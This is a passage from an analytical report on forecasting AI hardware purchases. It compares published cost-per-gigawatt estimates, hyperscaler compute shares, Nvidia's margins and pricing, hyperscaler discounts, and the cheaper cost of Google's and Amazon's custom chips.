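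| Estimate | Total per gigawatt | AI hardware per gigawatt | Hardware share | What the gigawatt measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | $44 billion | $30 billion | 68% | servers only |
| Epoch AI, current | $38 billion | $26 billion | 68% | all IT equipment |
| Bernstein, 2025 | $35 billion | about $20 billion | 58% | probably the whole facility |
| Barclays, 2025 | $50–60 billion | $32.5–42 billion | 65–70% | not specified |
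| Nvidia, 2025 | $60–80 billion | $40–50 billion | about 65% | not specified |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026 (derived) | $44 billion | $27 billion | 61% | all IT equipment |

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different equipment in each gigawatt. Epoch AI's newer figure is 14% lower than its older one, almost entirely for this reason. The older figure is per gigawatt of server power, while the newer one is per gigawatt of IT power, which also covers network switches and other equipment outside the servers. Epoch AI assumes that IT power is 1.14 times server power, so the older figure of $44 billion converts to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, almost the same as the newer figure. A gigawatt of total facility power also has to cover cooling and other building loads, so it supports fewer servers and costs only about $30 billion in both versions.

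Bernstein's gigawatt is probably facility power, although the report of its analysis doesn't say so. Bernstein prices a GB200 rack of 72 GPUs at $5.9 million, of which $3.4 million is computing hardware and $2.5 million is the physical infrastructure around it. At that price, $35 billion buys about 5,900 racks, so each rack accounts for roughly 169 kilowatts of the gigawatt. Epoch AI's figure of 2,080 watts of IT power per GPU gives 150 kilowatts per rack, and the other 19 kilowatts is about what efficient cooling would use. If the gigawatt is facility power, Bernstein's $35 billion should be compared with Epoch AI's $30 billion.

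The estimates also treat power supply differently. Epoch AI assumes grid electricity, so its model includes the cost of substations but not of a power plant. Epoch AI notes that on-site generation would probably raise the total. Bernstein includes generators and turbines, at about 6% of the total. Goldman Sachs adds $2.5 billion per gigawatt for new power. These differences change the hardware share by only a few percentage points.

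The usual explanation for Nvidia's much higher figure is that it reflects a different chip generation. Bernstein suggests that Nvidia was looking ahead to later GPUs that will cost more per gigawatt. At 150 kilowatts per rack, a gigawatt of IT power supports about 6,700 GB200 racks. Even the low end of Nvidia's $40–50 billion would mean $6 million of hardware per rack, compared with Bernstein's $3.4 million. So Nvidia's figure can't be for GB200 systems at anything close to Bernstein's prices.

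It doesn't fit Goldman Sachs's assumptions for Vera Rubin either. Goldman Sachs assumes that each GPU costs $80,500, including its share of the server, and draws 3,000 watts. A gigawatt then supports about 333,000 GPUs, which cost $26.8 billion. That is close to Epoch AI's $26 billion for the GB200, though Goldman Sachs's figure may leave out some of the network between racks. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has been almost flat over time. Nvidia has an interest in a high number, and the short seller Jim Chanos has pointed out that its figures are well above what data center companies tell their own investors. This dispute has little effect on the compute share. Nvidia's estimates of hardware cost and total cost are both high, so its implied share is about 65%, in line with Barclays and Epoch AI.

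### Goldman Sachs's baseline

Goldman Sachs's model also splits AI investment for the whole industry. Its April 2026 estimate for that year was $765 billion, with $494 billion (65%) for compute, $232 billion for data centers and $39 billion for power.

Lee and Greenbaum start with Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's data center revenue and assume that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on compute. They then work out how much building and power the implied number of chips would need, at $15 million per megawatt for data centers. The 65% share therefore follows from their price assumptions, not from observed company spending, and a forecaster should not count it as independent confirmation.

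For a completely new gigawatt, the assumptions put compute at only 61% of spending: $26.8 billion for compute, $15 billion for the data center and $2.5 billion for power. The industry figure is higher because Lee and Greenbaum assume that 15% of the space needed in 2026 already exists. Chips installed in existing buildings add to compute spending without adding much to construction spending. They raise the existing share of space to 30% by 2031, and compute reaches 69% of their total.

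Construction prices matter about as much. If data centers cost $11 million per megawatt instead of $15 million, construction spending in 2026 falls to $170 billion and compute rises to 70% of the total. At $19 million per megawatt, compute falls to 60%. Current market estimates for next-generation AI data centers run from $15 million to $20 million per megawatt, so the lower half of the 60% to 70% range looks more likely than the upper half.

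Goldman Sachs's $765 billion total covers AI investment by every buyer, including many that aren't hyperscalers, and leaves out warehouses and ordinary servers. It is therefore not comparable to the four hyperscalers' combined guidance of $720–740 billion, even though the two figures are close. Treating $494 billion as hyperscalers' 2026 spending on AI hardware would be a bad mistake.

All of these models are also for data centers that use mostly Nvidia hardware. Bernstein finds that racks built around custom chips would cut the total cost of a data center by about 19%. If the whole saving comes from hardware, the hardware share falls from 58% to about 48% (39 ÷ 81). Each dollar of hardware spending then buys more computing power, so a lower hardware share at Google or Amazon does not necessarily mean less compute.

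### Nvidia's revenue as a check

Nvidia's sales provide an estimate of AI spending that doesn't rely on the buyers' own categories. Epoch AI multiplies Nvidia's data center revenue by analysts' estimates of each customer's share, then divides by the customer's total capex. It does this for Microsoft and Meta because both rely mainly on Nvidia for AI chips. The ratio grew rapidly through 2023 and reached about 30% at both companies in 2024.

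The same arithmetic gives rough figures for 2025. Epoch AI notes that $10 billion would be about 5% of Nvidia's data center revenue that year, which implies a total of around $200 billion. Its main estimates attribute 21% of that revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta and 7–8% to Oracle. Its separate capex-based model gives 18% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta.

| Company | Purchases from Nvidia, 2025 | Capex, 2025 | Ratio |
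|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $36–42 billion | about $110 billion | 33–38% |
| Meta | $22–26 billion | $72 billion | 31–36% |
| Oracle | $14–16 billion | about $35 billion | 40–46% |

This ratio is lower than the compute share because Nvidia does not supply everything in an AI server. Based on Bernstein's breakdown, total spending on AI hardware would be about 1.5 times purchases from Nvidia if Nvidia supplied only the GPUs (58 ÷ 39), and 1.05 times if it also supplied all the CPUs and networking (58 ÷ 55). Nvidia's data center revenue includes a good deal of networking, so the actual multiple is somewhere between the two. Applying both multiples gives a compute share for 2025 of about 34–57% at Microsoft, 32–54% at Meta and 42–68% at Oracle. These ranges leave out AMD and custom chips, which are a small part of the total at these companies.

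For 2025, the check is weaker than it looks. Analysts' estimates of who bought Nvidia's chips mostly stop in early 2025. When Epoch AI carried Meta's 11% share forward, the ratio of Nvidia purchases to capex fell, which seemed wrong for a company rapidly expanding its AI spending. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%, partly to make the ratio look plausible. Because Epoch AI partly used Meta's capex to arrive at the 36%, a forecaster can't use that figure as evidence about Meta's capex, though the 2024 ratio does not have this problem.

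Timing also pushes the ratio up. Nvidia often sells to the firms that assemble servers and books the revenue when it delivers to them, while the hyperscaler may record the finished server a quarter later. When sales are growing fast, the ratio therefore compares a later, larger batch of chips with an earlier, smaller amount of capex. Oracle's figures have another mismatch, because its $35 billion covers the twelve months to November 2025.

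For Google, the approach gives only a lower limit because it leaves out the servers and networks around the TPUs. Epoch AI attributes about 9% of Nvidia's data center revenue to Google, or roughly $18 billion, and estimates from Broadcom's disclosures that Google spent another $12–13 billion on TPU chips. Together, these amount to about 34% of Google's $90 billion of capex in 2025.

### Why a growing company spends more on construction

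Cost-per-gigawatt figures describe a finished data center, but a hyperscaler's capex in any one year covers both chips for buildings that are nearly ready and construction of buildings that will need chips later. If a company adds more capacity every year, it is building more capacity than it is filling with chips, so compute makes up a smaller share of its capex than of the total cost of any of its finished sites.

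Suppose that a company pays for construction one year before it buys the hardware. Let *h* be the hardware cost per gigawatt, *c* the construction cost per gigawatt, and *G* the factor by which the capacity it adds grows each year. For every gigawatt of chips it installs this year, it is building space for *G* gigawatts next year, so:

compute share = h ÷ (h + c × G)

With Epoch AI's costs of $26 billion and $12 billion, a company that adds the same capacity every year (G = 1) has a share of 68%, the same as a finished site. Hyperscaler capex has been growing about 70% a year. If capacity additions grow at that rate and the lead is one year, the share is 26 ÷ (26 + 12 × 1.7), or 56%. With a two-year lead, G is 1.7² and the share drops to 43%. Epoch AI found that large sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, but companies spread their payments over that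 time, so a lead of about a year seems reasonable.

Microsoft's spending fits this pattern. In CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, says that for several years the company was short of space and power for its chips, not really of the chips themselves. During that time, it put half of its capex into long-lived assets. As space has become available, more of the money has gone to equipment.

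When growth slows, the share rises instead. If the growth in capacity additions fell from 70% to 30% a year, the formula would give a share of 63% instead of 56%. Hardware purchases would therefore grow faster than total capex for a while, and a forecaster who kept the old share would underestimate them. Replacing old servers in existing buildings also raises the share at a growing company, as does renting buildings on operating leases.

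### A range for each company

The remaining unknown is how much of the spending on servers and networks is for AI. Microsoft offers the best clue. Its purchases from Nvidia were 33–38% of capex in 2025. If short-lived assets were about half of capex throughout that year, as they were in July–September, then Nvidia alone accounted for 65–75% of them. The rest of the AI servers would take the AI part higher, while ordinary CPUs, storage and replacements have to fit in what remains. A range of 75–90% seems fair for Microsoft, and it is the best available guess for the others. It gives these compute shares for 2026, rounded to the nearest five points:

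| Company | Starting point | Compute share, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | "vast majority" of capex on equipment, taken as 85–95% | 60–80% |
| Microsoft | about 71% of capex on short-lived assets | 55–65% |
| Meta | no disclosure; Nvidia purchases and the cost of a gigawatt | 45–60% |
| Alphabet | 65% of technical infrastructure, or about 60% of capex | 45–55% |
| Amazon | AWS at 71% of capex, with an equipment share like Alphabet's | 30–40% |

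Microsoft's 71% is an average over the calendar year, with two-thirds in the first half and three-quarters in the second. If the three-quarters share lasts through 2027, Microsoft's range for that year becomes 55–70%. Part of that increase would come from the change in lease accounting, so the higher range applies only to capex figures that use the new accounting.

Oracle's equipment share would give a range of 65–85%, but its purchases from Nvidia look low for a share that high, so the range in the table is five points lower. Meta's range has the least support. The Nvidia check gives 32–54% for 2025, while a growing company that built only AI sites would spend about 56% of its capex on AI hardware. Outside investors are also paying for some of Meta's construction, which raises the hardware share of Meta's own capex further.

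Amazon's range is well below the 48% that Dean assumed for 2025. AWS accounts for 71% of Amazon's capex, so it would have to put 68% of its own spending into AI hardware to reach 48%. That is the share at a finished Nvidia site with no ordinary servers. It is hard to believe for AWS, which is still constructing buildings for future years, uses many cheaper custom chips, and runs the largest ordinary cloud business in this group.

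The differences between companies have a large effect on the total. Applying the ranges for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft to the midpoints of their October guidance gives $310–390 billion of AI hardware in 2026, or 43–54% of their combined capex. A flat 65%, taken from the cost of a finished data center, would give about $475 billion. The errors in the company ranges won't fully cancel out, because they all depend on the same guess about AI's share of server spending. If the true share is 70% at Microsoft, it is probably below 75% at Alphabet and Amazon too.

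## Pricing Nvidia accelerators and the effect of Nvidia's margin

After the compute share, the next input to the core formula is the price per H100e. Published prices for the same Nvidia chip can differ by a factor of more than two because they cover different equipment. Some cover only the chip, while others add its share of the server, of the server and network, or of the whole data center with its power supply. The compute share covers AI servers and the network linking them, so the right price to use is the one for the chip, server and network together.

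### Four prices for one Blackwell GPU

*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports Bernstein's breakdown of the $5.9 million cost of a GB200 rack, which is enough to calculate all four prices for that product. GPUs make up 39% of the cost, networking 13%, and computing hardware as a whole 58%. The table's last column applies each price to the hypothetical company that spends $60 billion on AI servers and their network.

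| What the price covers | Per GPU | Per H100e | H100e for $60 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | $32,000 | $12,600 | 4.7 million |
| Chip and server | $36,600 | $14,500 | 4.1 million |
| Chip, server and network | $47,200 | $18,700 | 3.2 million |
| All of these, with building and power | $81,900 | $32,400 | 1.9 million |

Only the third row matches what the $60 billion pays for. Using the bare-chip price would overstate the company's purchases by 48%, and using the full cost would understate them by 42%.

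Quotes for a whole rack tend to fall between the second and third rows. A GB200 rack includes the switches and cables that connect its 72 GPUs, which Bernstein appears to count as networking, but not the equipment that connects racks to each other. For example, Epoch AI cites a report that Google ordered 400,000 GB200s in 2024 for about $15 billion, or $37,500 each. Epoch AI's estimate for racks with networking, less than $50,000 per GPU, agrees with the third row.

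Two other estimates are somewhat higher. Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion of hardware per gigawatt comes to $54,000 per GPU, at 2,080 watts of IT power each. Nvidia put its revenue at $25 billion per gigawatt of Blackwell systems in its August *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), which is $52,000 per GPU if the gigawatt is IT power. The later B300 draws about 2,258 watts, so the same revenue per gigawatt would be $56,000 per GPU, or about $22,000 per H100e if its 8-bit speed is no higher than the GB200's. A range of $19,000–22,000 per H100e therefore seems reasonable for Blackwell systems including their network, with the upper half more likely for the B300.

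### What a Vera Rubin GPU costs

Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin in August 2026. Vera Rubin generated $20 billion in its first quarter on sale (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). This was about 19% of Nvidia's data center revenue that quarter, so Blackwell still made up most of what hyperscalers bought from Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia sells the new rack as the NVL72, so it has apparently dropped its plan to count each die as a GPU, and a price per GPU is again a price per package.

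Converting that price to a price per H100e requires Rubin's dense 8-bit speed. If that speed is half of the 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second that Nvidia announced, one Rubin package is worth 12.6 H100e. But Nvidia may have favored the 4-bit format more strongly, as it did with the B300. There it raised the 4-bit speed by 50% and left the 8-bit speed unchanged, which made the 8-bit speed a third of the 4-bit speed. At that ratio, Rubin's 8-bit speed would be about 16,700 trillion operations a second, or 8.4 H100e. The prices below use this more cautious figure. At 12.6 H100e, they would all be a third lower.

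Three organizations have published figures that imply a price:

- Goldman Sachs's $80,500 per GPU includes its share of the server. The construction and power costs that Lee and Greenbaum assume add $45,000 and $7,500 per GPU.
- Nvidia puts its revenue at about $40 billion per gigawatt of Vera Rubin, out of a total cost of about $60 billion. It expects a 4.25-gigawatt campus for OpenAI to hold about 1.5 million GPUs, or one for every 2,830 watts.
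- Foxconn, which assembles servers, estimates $9.1 million per rack and up to $47 billion for a gigawatt with 3,557 racks, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

| What the price covers | Basis | Per GPU | Per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Goldman Sachs, less a server in Bernstein's proportions | $70,000 | $8,400 |
| Chip and server | Goldman Sachs | $80,500 | $9,600 |
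| Chip and rack | Foxconn | $126,000 | $15,000 |
| Chip, server and network | Nvidia | $113,000 | $13,400 |
| All of these, with building and power | Goldman Sachs | $133,000 | $15,800 |
| All of these, with building and power | Nvidia | $170,000 | $20,200 |
| All of these, with building and power | Foxconn | $184,000 | $21,800 |

Adding a network in the proportion that Bernstein found for the GB200 would raise Goldman Sachs's estimate from $80,500 to about $104,000, only 8% below Nvidia's figure. Nvidia's figure is probably a ceiling on what a typical buyer pays Nvidia, because it describes a revenue opportunity that includes Groq chips, an optional add-on for generating text very quickly. But it excludes parts from other suppliers, and Goldman Sachs's estimate dates from April, before Nvidia's latest warning about memory prices. Foxconn's rack price is the hardest to reconcile with the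 others, and it comes from a secondhand report. The best range for chip, server and network together seems to be $105,000–115,000 per GPU, or about $12,500–13,700 per H100e.

With server and network included, a Rubin GPU costs more than twice as much as a Blackwell GB200 GPU, but its price per H100e is roughly a third lower. Comparing prices that include different components can obscure this improvement. Bernstein's figures put the full cost of a GB200 GPU at $81,900, almost the same as Goldman Sachs's price for a Rubin GPU and its server, so treating both as GPU prices would make Rubin appear to cost no more than Blackwell.

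When a company buys both generations, its average price per H100e is its total spending divided by the total H100e it buys. Suppose a company spends $1 million, 20% on Rubin at $13,000 per H100e and 80% on Blackwell at $20,000. It gets 15.4 + 40.0 = 55.4 H100e, for an average of about $18,100. Weighting the two prices by their shares of spending gives $18,600, which is slightly too high. With an even split, that method gives $16,500 instead of the correct $15,800.

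Nvidia said in August that AWS would deploy another 2 million of its GPUs over about two years, or about a million a year. At these prices, they would cost $105–115 billion a year with servers and network if all were Rubin packages. Amazon's compute-share range allows only $66–88 billion for AI hardware in 2026, including Trainium. Either Amazon's AI spending will rise steeply by 2028 or many of the GPUs will be cheaper models. Amazon plans to spend more in 2027, so the announcement does not justify raising its compute share for 2026.

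### How the margin sets the price

Much of the price of an Nvidia chip is profit. Gross margin is the share of a seller's revenue left after the direct cost of making the product. If a chip costs *C* to make and sells for *P*, the margin *m* is (P − C) ÷ P. Rearranging this gives:

P = C ÷ (1 − m)

A chip sells for four times its cost at a 75% margin (1 ÷ 0.25) and 2.5 times its cost at 60%. If a chip costs $8,000 to make, lowering the margin from 75% to 60% cuts the price from $32,000 to $20,000, so a dollar buys 1.6 times as many chips. The higher the margin, the more each percentage point affects the price. Near 75%, one point changes the price by about 4% if costs stay the same.

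In its November 2026 results, Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter ending in October, compared with 75.0% in the previous quarter and 73.4% a year earlier. At 74.8%, Nvidia's products sold for an average of 3.97 times their direct cost. This margin covers the whole company, including products for customers outside data centers, which brought in about 7% of revenue. Lee and Greenbaum put the margin on data center GPUs at roughly 75%, so the company-wide figure is a fair substitute for the data center GPU margin.

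Bernstein estimates that Nvidia's gross profit makes up about 29% of the total cost of an AI data center. That is roughly $10 billion per gigawatt, or $24,000 per GB200 GPU. Bernstein's stated inputs give a slightly lower share of 27%, based on a 70% margin on GPUs that account for 39% of the cost. Profit on Nvidia's CPUs could explain the difference.

A lower margin makes a whole data center cheaper by a smaller percentage than it does the chip, because most of the other costs stay the same. The next table uses Bernstein's GB200 prices and assumes that Nvidia's margin on the GPU falls from 75% to 60%:

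| What the price covers | At a 75% margin | At a 60% margin | GPUs per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | $32,000 | $20,000 | 1.60 times as many |
| Chip, server and network | $47,200 | $35,200 | 1.34 times as many |
| All of these, with building and power | $81,900 | $69,900 | 1.17 times as many |

So a forecaster who puts the full factor of 1.6 into the core formula will usually overstate the effect of a price cut. The middle figure of 1.34 assumes that Nvidia earns its margin only on the GPU. If Nvidia also supplied all the CPUs and networking and cut its margin on them by the same amount, the figure would be 1.56. Nvidia sells a lot of networking, so the figure for a real buyer is between 1.34 and 1.56.

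### Why a falling margin can mean dearer chips

Nvidia's margin is about to fall, but its chips are not getting cheaper. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing, lists margin guidance of 71–72% for the quarter ending in January 2027. In August, Nvidia attributed the expected drop to the price of memory, which it said would rise further in 2027.

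The formula for price contains both cost and margin, so the margin alone can't show which way the price has moved. Suppose that a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000:

| What changes | Cost | Price | Margin | Chips per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10,000 | $40,000 | 75% | |
| Memory adds $2,000, and Nvidia absorbs it | $12,000 | $40,000 | 70% | unchanged |
| Memory adds $2,000, and Nvidia adds $2,000 to the price | $12,000 | $42,000 | 71.4% | 5% fewer |
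| Memory adds $2,000, and Nvidia keeps its margin | $12,000 | $48,000 | 75% | 17% fewer |
| Nvidia raises its price with no change in cost | $10,000 | $48,000 | 79.2% | 17% fewer |
| A competitor forces Nvidia to cut its price | $10,000 | $35,000 | 71.4% | 14% more |

Nvidia's margin is 71.4% in two cases, but buyers get fewer chips for their money in one and more in the other. In both cases with a price of $48,000, a hyperscaler with a fixed budget can buy the same number of chips, although the extra money covers more expensive memory and Nvidia's usual markup on it in one case and is all additional profit in the other.

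The cause of a price increase still matters for forecasting. When Nvidia raises its margin, the chip is no harder to make, so a rival can undercut the new price and Nvidia can reverse the increase. When memory becomes scarce, production costs rise for Nvidia and for rivals that use the same kinds of memory, and prices may not fall until memory makers add capacity. A hyperscaler therefore has much more reason to switch to custom chips when Nvidia raises its margin than when memory prices rise.

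By Bernstein's late-2025 figures, memory makers received 3–4% of a data center's cost, or about $2,900 per GB200 GPU at the midpoint. If memory doubled in price and every seller passed on exactly the added cost, the price of a GPU with server and network would rise about 6%, from $47,200 to $50,100. If all of that memory were in parts Nvidia sells and the company kept a 75% margin on it, the increase would be $11,500, or 24%. Some of the memory goes into parts that Nvidia does not sell, so 24% is an upper limit for a doubling.

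Nvidia's guidance implies that its margin will fall from 74.8% to 71–72%, so direct costs would rise from 25.2 cents per dollar of revenue to 28–29 cents. If prices and product mix stay the same, that is a cost increase of roughly 11–15%. But the mix is changing as Vera Rubin replaces Blackwell, so memory may not account for all of the increase.

Buyers will start paying for some of Nvidia's higher costs from about February 2027, when its price increases take effect. In August, Nvidia did not say how large the increases would be, but it expected a margin of 72–73% for the fiscal year starting around that date. Raising the margin from 71.5% to 72.5% takes a price increase of about 4% if costs stop rising. If costs rise another 10%, the price must rise about 14% to reach the same margin (1.10 × 0.285 ÷ 0.275 = 1.14), and a dollar then buys 12% fewer chips. Nvidia expects memory to get more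 expensive, so 4% is probably too low. A forecaster who saw only that the expected margin was lower than in 2026 would project a lower price, when prices are in fact rising.

### Shortage and competition

High demand gives Nvidia little reason to cut prices. In August, the company expected revenue to grow about 70% in fiscal 2028, which covers most of calendar 2027, and supply to fall short of demand through at least the end of that fiscal year. Customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling. Shilov reports that Nvidia raised its fiscal 2028 forecast in November. On the August call, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon asked how much of the additional revenue would come from higher prices, and Huang did not give a figure. If prices for comparable equipment rose by 10%, for example, 70% more revenue would mean only about 55% more equipment (1.70 ÷ 1.10).

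When chips are in short supply, dividing budget by current price gives a more reliable estimate of chip purchases for one hyperscaler than for the whole industry. One hyperscaler can get more chips by raising its budget, because it can take supply that would have gone to another buyer. When every hyperscaler raises its budget at once, some of the extra money goes to higher prices or later deliveries, and the calculation can give more chips than Nvidia is able to make.

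Nvidia has been buying supply far in advance. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Memory commitments were $160 billion as of August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. If that amount is part of the $279 billion total, memory already made up 57% of it. These commitments should help Nvidia ship more in 2027, but they may also tie it to high memory prices.

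Competition puts downward pressure on Nvidia's margin. Lee and Greenbaum point out that the margin is far above those of other chip suppliers, which gives large buyers a strong reason to look for alternatives. Google and Amazon already have their own chips, and on the August call an analyst noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were designing theirs. Huang replied that many of these chips do only inference for one cloud or service, while customers can use Nvidia's systems for every stage of AI work and in any cloud. He also argued that about half of Nvidia's data center business comes from customers that need a complete system and do not buy custom chips. Sales to those customers would protect Nvidia's average margin even if hyperscalers negotiated lower prices, so a stable company-wide margin would be weak evidence that hyperscalers were paying the same as before.

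Nvidia can also compete without lowering its prices. It has invested nearly $50 billion in AI developers and promises some smaller cloud companies a minimum income from part of their capacity, which makes it easier for them to borrow. It has also given certain large customers more time to pay. Such help can make Nvidia's hardware more attractive without reducing its gross margin or the capex a hyperscaler records, so the invoice price is still the right one for a forecast based on capex.

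Nvidia's margin seems unlikely to fall to 60% in 2027. Supply is short, Nvidia has already arranged price increases, and its August guidance was 72–73%. The 60% case is more useful for later years, when memory may be easier to get and custom chips may have taken more of the market.

### Discounts for the largest buyers

A price averaged over all of Nvidia's customers needs a final adjustment. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay about 5–10% less for Hopper and Blackwell servers than neoclouds, which are smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Dividing a hyperscaler's spending by the average price therefore underestimates how many chips it gets.

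Epoch AI derives a correction for this. Let *P* be the price that ordinary customers pay, *d* the hyperscalers' discount and *h* the share of chips that hyperscalers buy. The average price is then:

h × P × (1 − d) + (1 − h) × P = P × (1 − h × d)

A hyperscaler pays P × (1 − d). Dividing the average price by the hyperscaler's price gives the number of chips it gets for every one that the average price implies:

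(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Suppose hyperscalers buy half of all chips at a 10% discount. If other customers pay $100 per chip, hyperscalers pay $90 and the average price is $95. The correction to a projection based on the average price is then 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06. With a 5% discount, it is about 1.03. A projection of 3 million H100e would rise to about 3.17 million with the 10% discount and 3.08 million with the 5% discount.

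Strictly, *h* is a share of chips, while Nvidia reports shares of revenue. If hyperscalers account for half of the revenue and get a 10% discount, they receive 52.6% of the chips, and the correction falls from 1.056 to 1.053, a negligible difference. Epoch AI also notes that Nvidia supports neoclouds to avoid depending on a few powerful buyers, which may limit the discount.

The correction depends on which buyer paid the price. Google's $37,500 per GB200 is already a hyperscaler's price, so correcting it would count the discount twice. A price that a neocloud paid needs a larger correction, 1 ÷ (1 − d), or 1.11 for a 10% discount. A forecaster who raises the hyperscalers' chip counts in a world total must also lower everyone else's. In the example with prices of $90 and $100, the other customers get only 95% as many chips as the average price implies.

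## Accounting for cheaper custom chips

Google and Amazon fill part of their data centers with accelerators they design themselves, so the Nvidia prices in the previous section are too high for those chips. Neither company publishes what it pays for them, so a forecaster has to work out the price from estimates of what the chip and the equipment around it cost.

### Where the saving comes from

Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs. Broadcom does the detailed physical design and places the orders with TSMC, the foundry that makes the chips, and Google then buys the finished chips from Broadcom. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data puts Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs at around 60% (plausibly 50–65%), compared with about 75% for Nvidia.

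The seventh-generation TPU (TPUv7, or Ironwood) costs about $5,000 to make, and Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for it. At Nvidia's margin, the same chip would cost about $20,000.

Amazon does more of the work itself because it owns a chip designer, Annapurna Labs. Its outside partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom earns from TPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, or $6,100 per H100e for the bare chip.

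Designing a chip also costs money, but companies record their own design work as research spending, not capex. Dean likewise leaves design costs out when projecting what an AI company would pay for in-house chips. Excluding these costs is right for converting capex into chips, but it makes custom chips look cheaper than they are, especially in small programs. A $2 billion design effort adds $1,000 per chip if the company makes 2 million chips and $10,000 if it makes 200,000.

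### Google's chip bill

Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025. The estimate starts from Broadcom's AI chip revenue, which was about $20 billion that year. Custom accelerators made up around 65% of it, or $13 billion, and Google probably accounted for about 90% of those. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip owners puts Google's deliveries at roughly 2 million TPUs a year, so the average price was $6,000–6,500 per chip.

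The 2025 average of $6,000 per chip is a poor guide to 2026 because it mixes very different chips. Google paid about $4,100 for the v6e, a low-cost model, and about $6,000 for the v5p. The $12,000 TPUv7 entered production only in the second half of 2025, and most of its expansion came later. A TPUv7 is worth 2.33 H100e, so its bare-chip price is about $5,100 per H100e. Dividing the 2025 average by 2.33 would give about $2,600 per H100e, half the correct figure.

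Small changes in the assumed mix can greatly change the estimate of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, one revision of the TPU model raised the estimated number of chips by 5% and their cost by 3%, but their computing power by 36%, so the implied price per H100e fell by 24%.

### Spending per H100e in 2024

Dean's figures for 2024 include the servers. Dean took estimates of each company's spending on AI servers from Omdia, a research firm, and divided them by estimates of the H100e each company gained:

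| Company | Spending on AI servers | H100e gained | Spending per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $22 billion | 1 million | $22,000 |
| Meta | $20 billion | 550,000 | $36,000 |
| Amazon | $26 billion | 700,000 | $37,000 |
| Microsoft | $32 billion | 800,000 | $39,000 |

Google spent about 40% less per H100e than the others. Amazon and Meta gained little from their own chips because their programs were at an earlier stage. The H100e counts are rough estimates, and any error in them causes a corresponding error in the price per H100e.

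Google's $22,000 average includes Nvidia GPUs as well as TPUs, so it overstates the price of a TPU system. Epoch AI cites an Omdia estimate that Google bought 169,000 Hopper GPUs in 2024. At $38,000 each, close to what Microsoft paid, they would have cost $6.4 billion. The remaining $15.6 billion would have bought 831,000 H100e of TPUs at about $19,000 per H100e, half the Nvidia price.

Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $7–7.5 billion on the TPU chips alone in 2024, so the complete server systems cost roughly 2.15 times as much as the chips in them.

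### Adding servers and network to a TPU

Analysts can also price a complete system from its cost per gigawatt. Morgan Stanley estimates that a gigawatt data center costs a hyperscaler twice as much with Blackwell GPUs as with TPUs or Trainium, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Costs Twice As Much As Google And Amazon’s Custom AI* (2026).

That ratio is hard to believe for the whole data center. Half of Epoch AI's $38 billion is $19 billion, and construction takes $12 billion of that. The remaining $7 billion would barely pay for the roughly 600,000 bare TPUv7 chips that a gigawatt supports, leaving nothing for servers or networking. The ratio is more plausible for hardware alone, so the table below applies it only to hardware.

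| Method | Per TPUv7 | Per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Bare chip | $12,000 | $5,100 |
| Chip, marked up in Bernstein's proportions for a GB200 | $17,700 | $7,600 |
| Half the hardware cost of a Blackwell gigawatt (Morgan Stanley) | $21,700 | $9,300 |
| Chip × 2.15, the 2024 ratio | $25,800 | $11,100 |
| Chip, plus as many dollars of server and network as a GB200 | $27,200 | $11,700 |
| Hardware a third cheaper than Blackwell's (Bernstein) | $29,100 | $12,500 |

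The proportional markup is probably too low, because cables and power supplies don't get cheaper when the chip does. The last row uses Bernstein's saving for custom chips in general, not for the TPUv7. A range of $9,000–12,000 per H100e seems reasonable for a TPUv7 with its server and network. That is about half the $19,000–22,000 for Blackwell, the same ratio as in 2024.

Google claims a somewhat smaller advantage. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports Google's figure as a 44% lower total cost of ownership per TPUv7 than per GB200, which works out to 39% less per H100e.

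The price gap is much smaller for Nvidia's newest product, Vera Rubin, which costs $12,500–13,700 per H100e, about a quarter more than TPUv7. Google also has newer chips, the TPU 8t and 8i, so a forecaster should recheck both the half-price ratio and the narrower one before using either for 2027.

### Power, memory and software

Morgan Stanley thinks Blackwell is worth the extra money because it does more work per watt. Its figures are 6.0 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt for the GB300, 4.3 for the TPUv7 and 2.5 for Trainium3. If a gigawatt of custom chips costs half as much as a gigawatt of Blackwell, then by these figures the TPUv7 is 30% cheaper per H100e than Blackwell, and Trainium3 is 20% more expensive.

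But Morgan Stanley seems to have used the sparse speed for Blackwell and the dense speed for the TPU. At its dense speed of about 5,000 trillion operations a second, a GB300 GPU would have to run on about 830 watts to reach 6.0, but it is rated at 1,400 watts. The sparse speed implies about 1,670 watts, which is plausible for a GPU plus its share of the server's power. The TPUv7's 4.3 is consistent with its dense speed at about 1,070 watts, slightly above its rated 960.

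The last column below uses dense speeds for every chip, with Epoch AI's IT power for the first three and Nvidia's 2,830 watts for Vera Rubin:

| Chip | Morgan Stanley's figure | Dense speed per watt of IT power |
|---|---|---|
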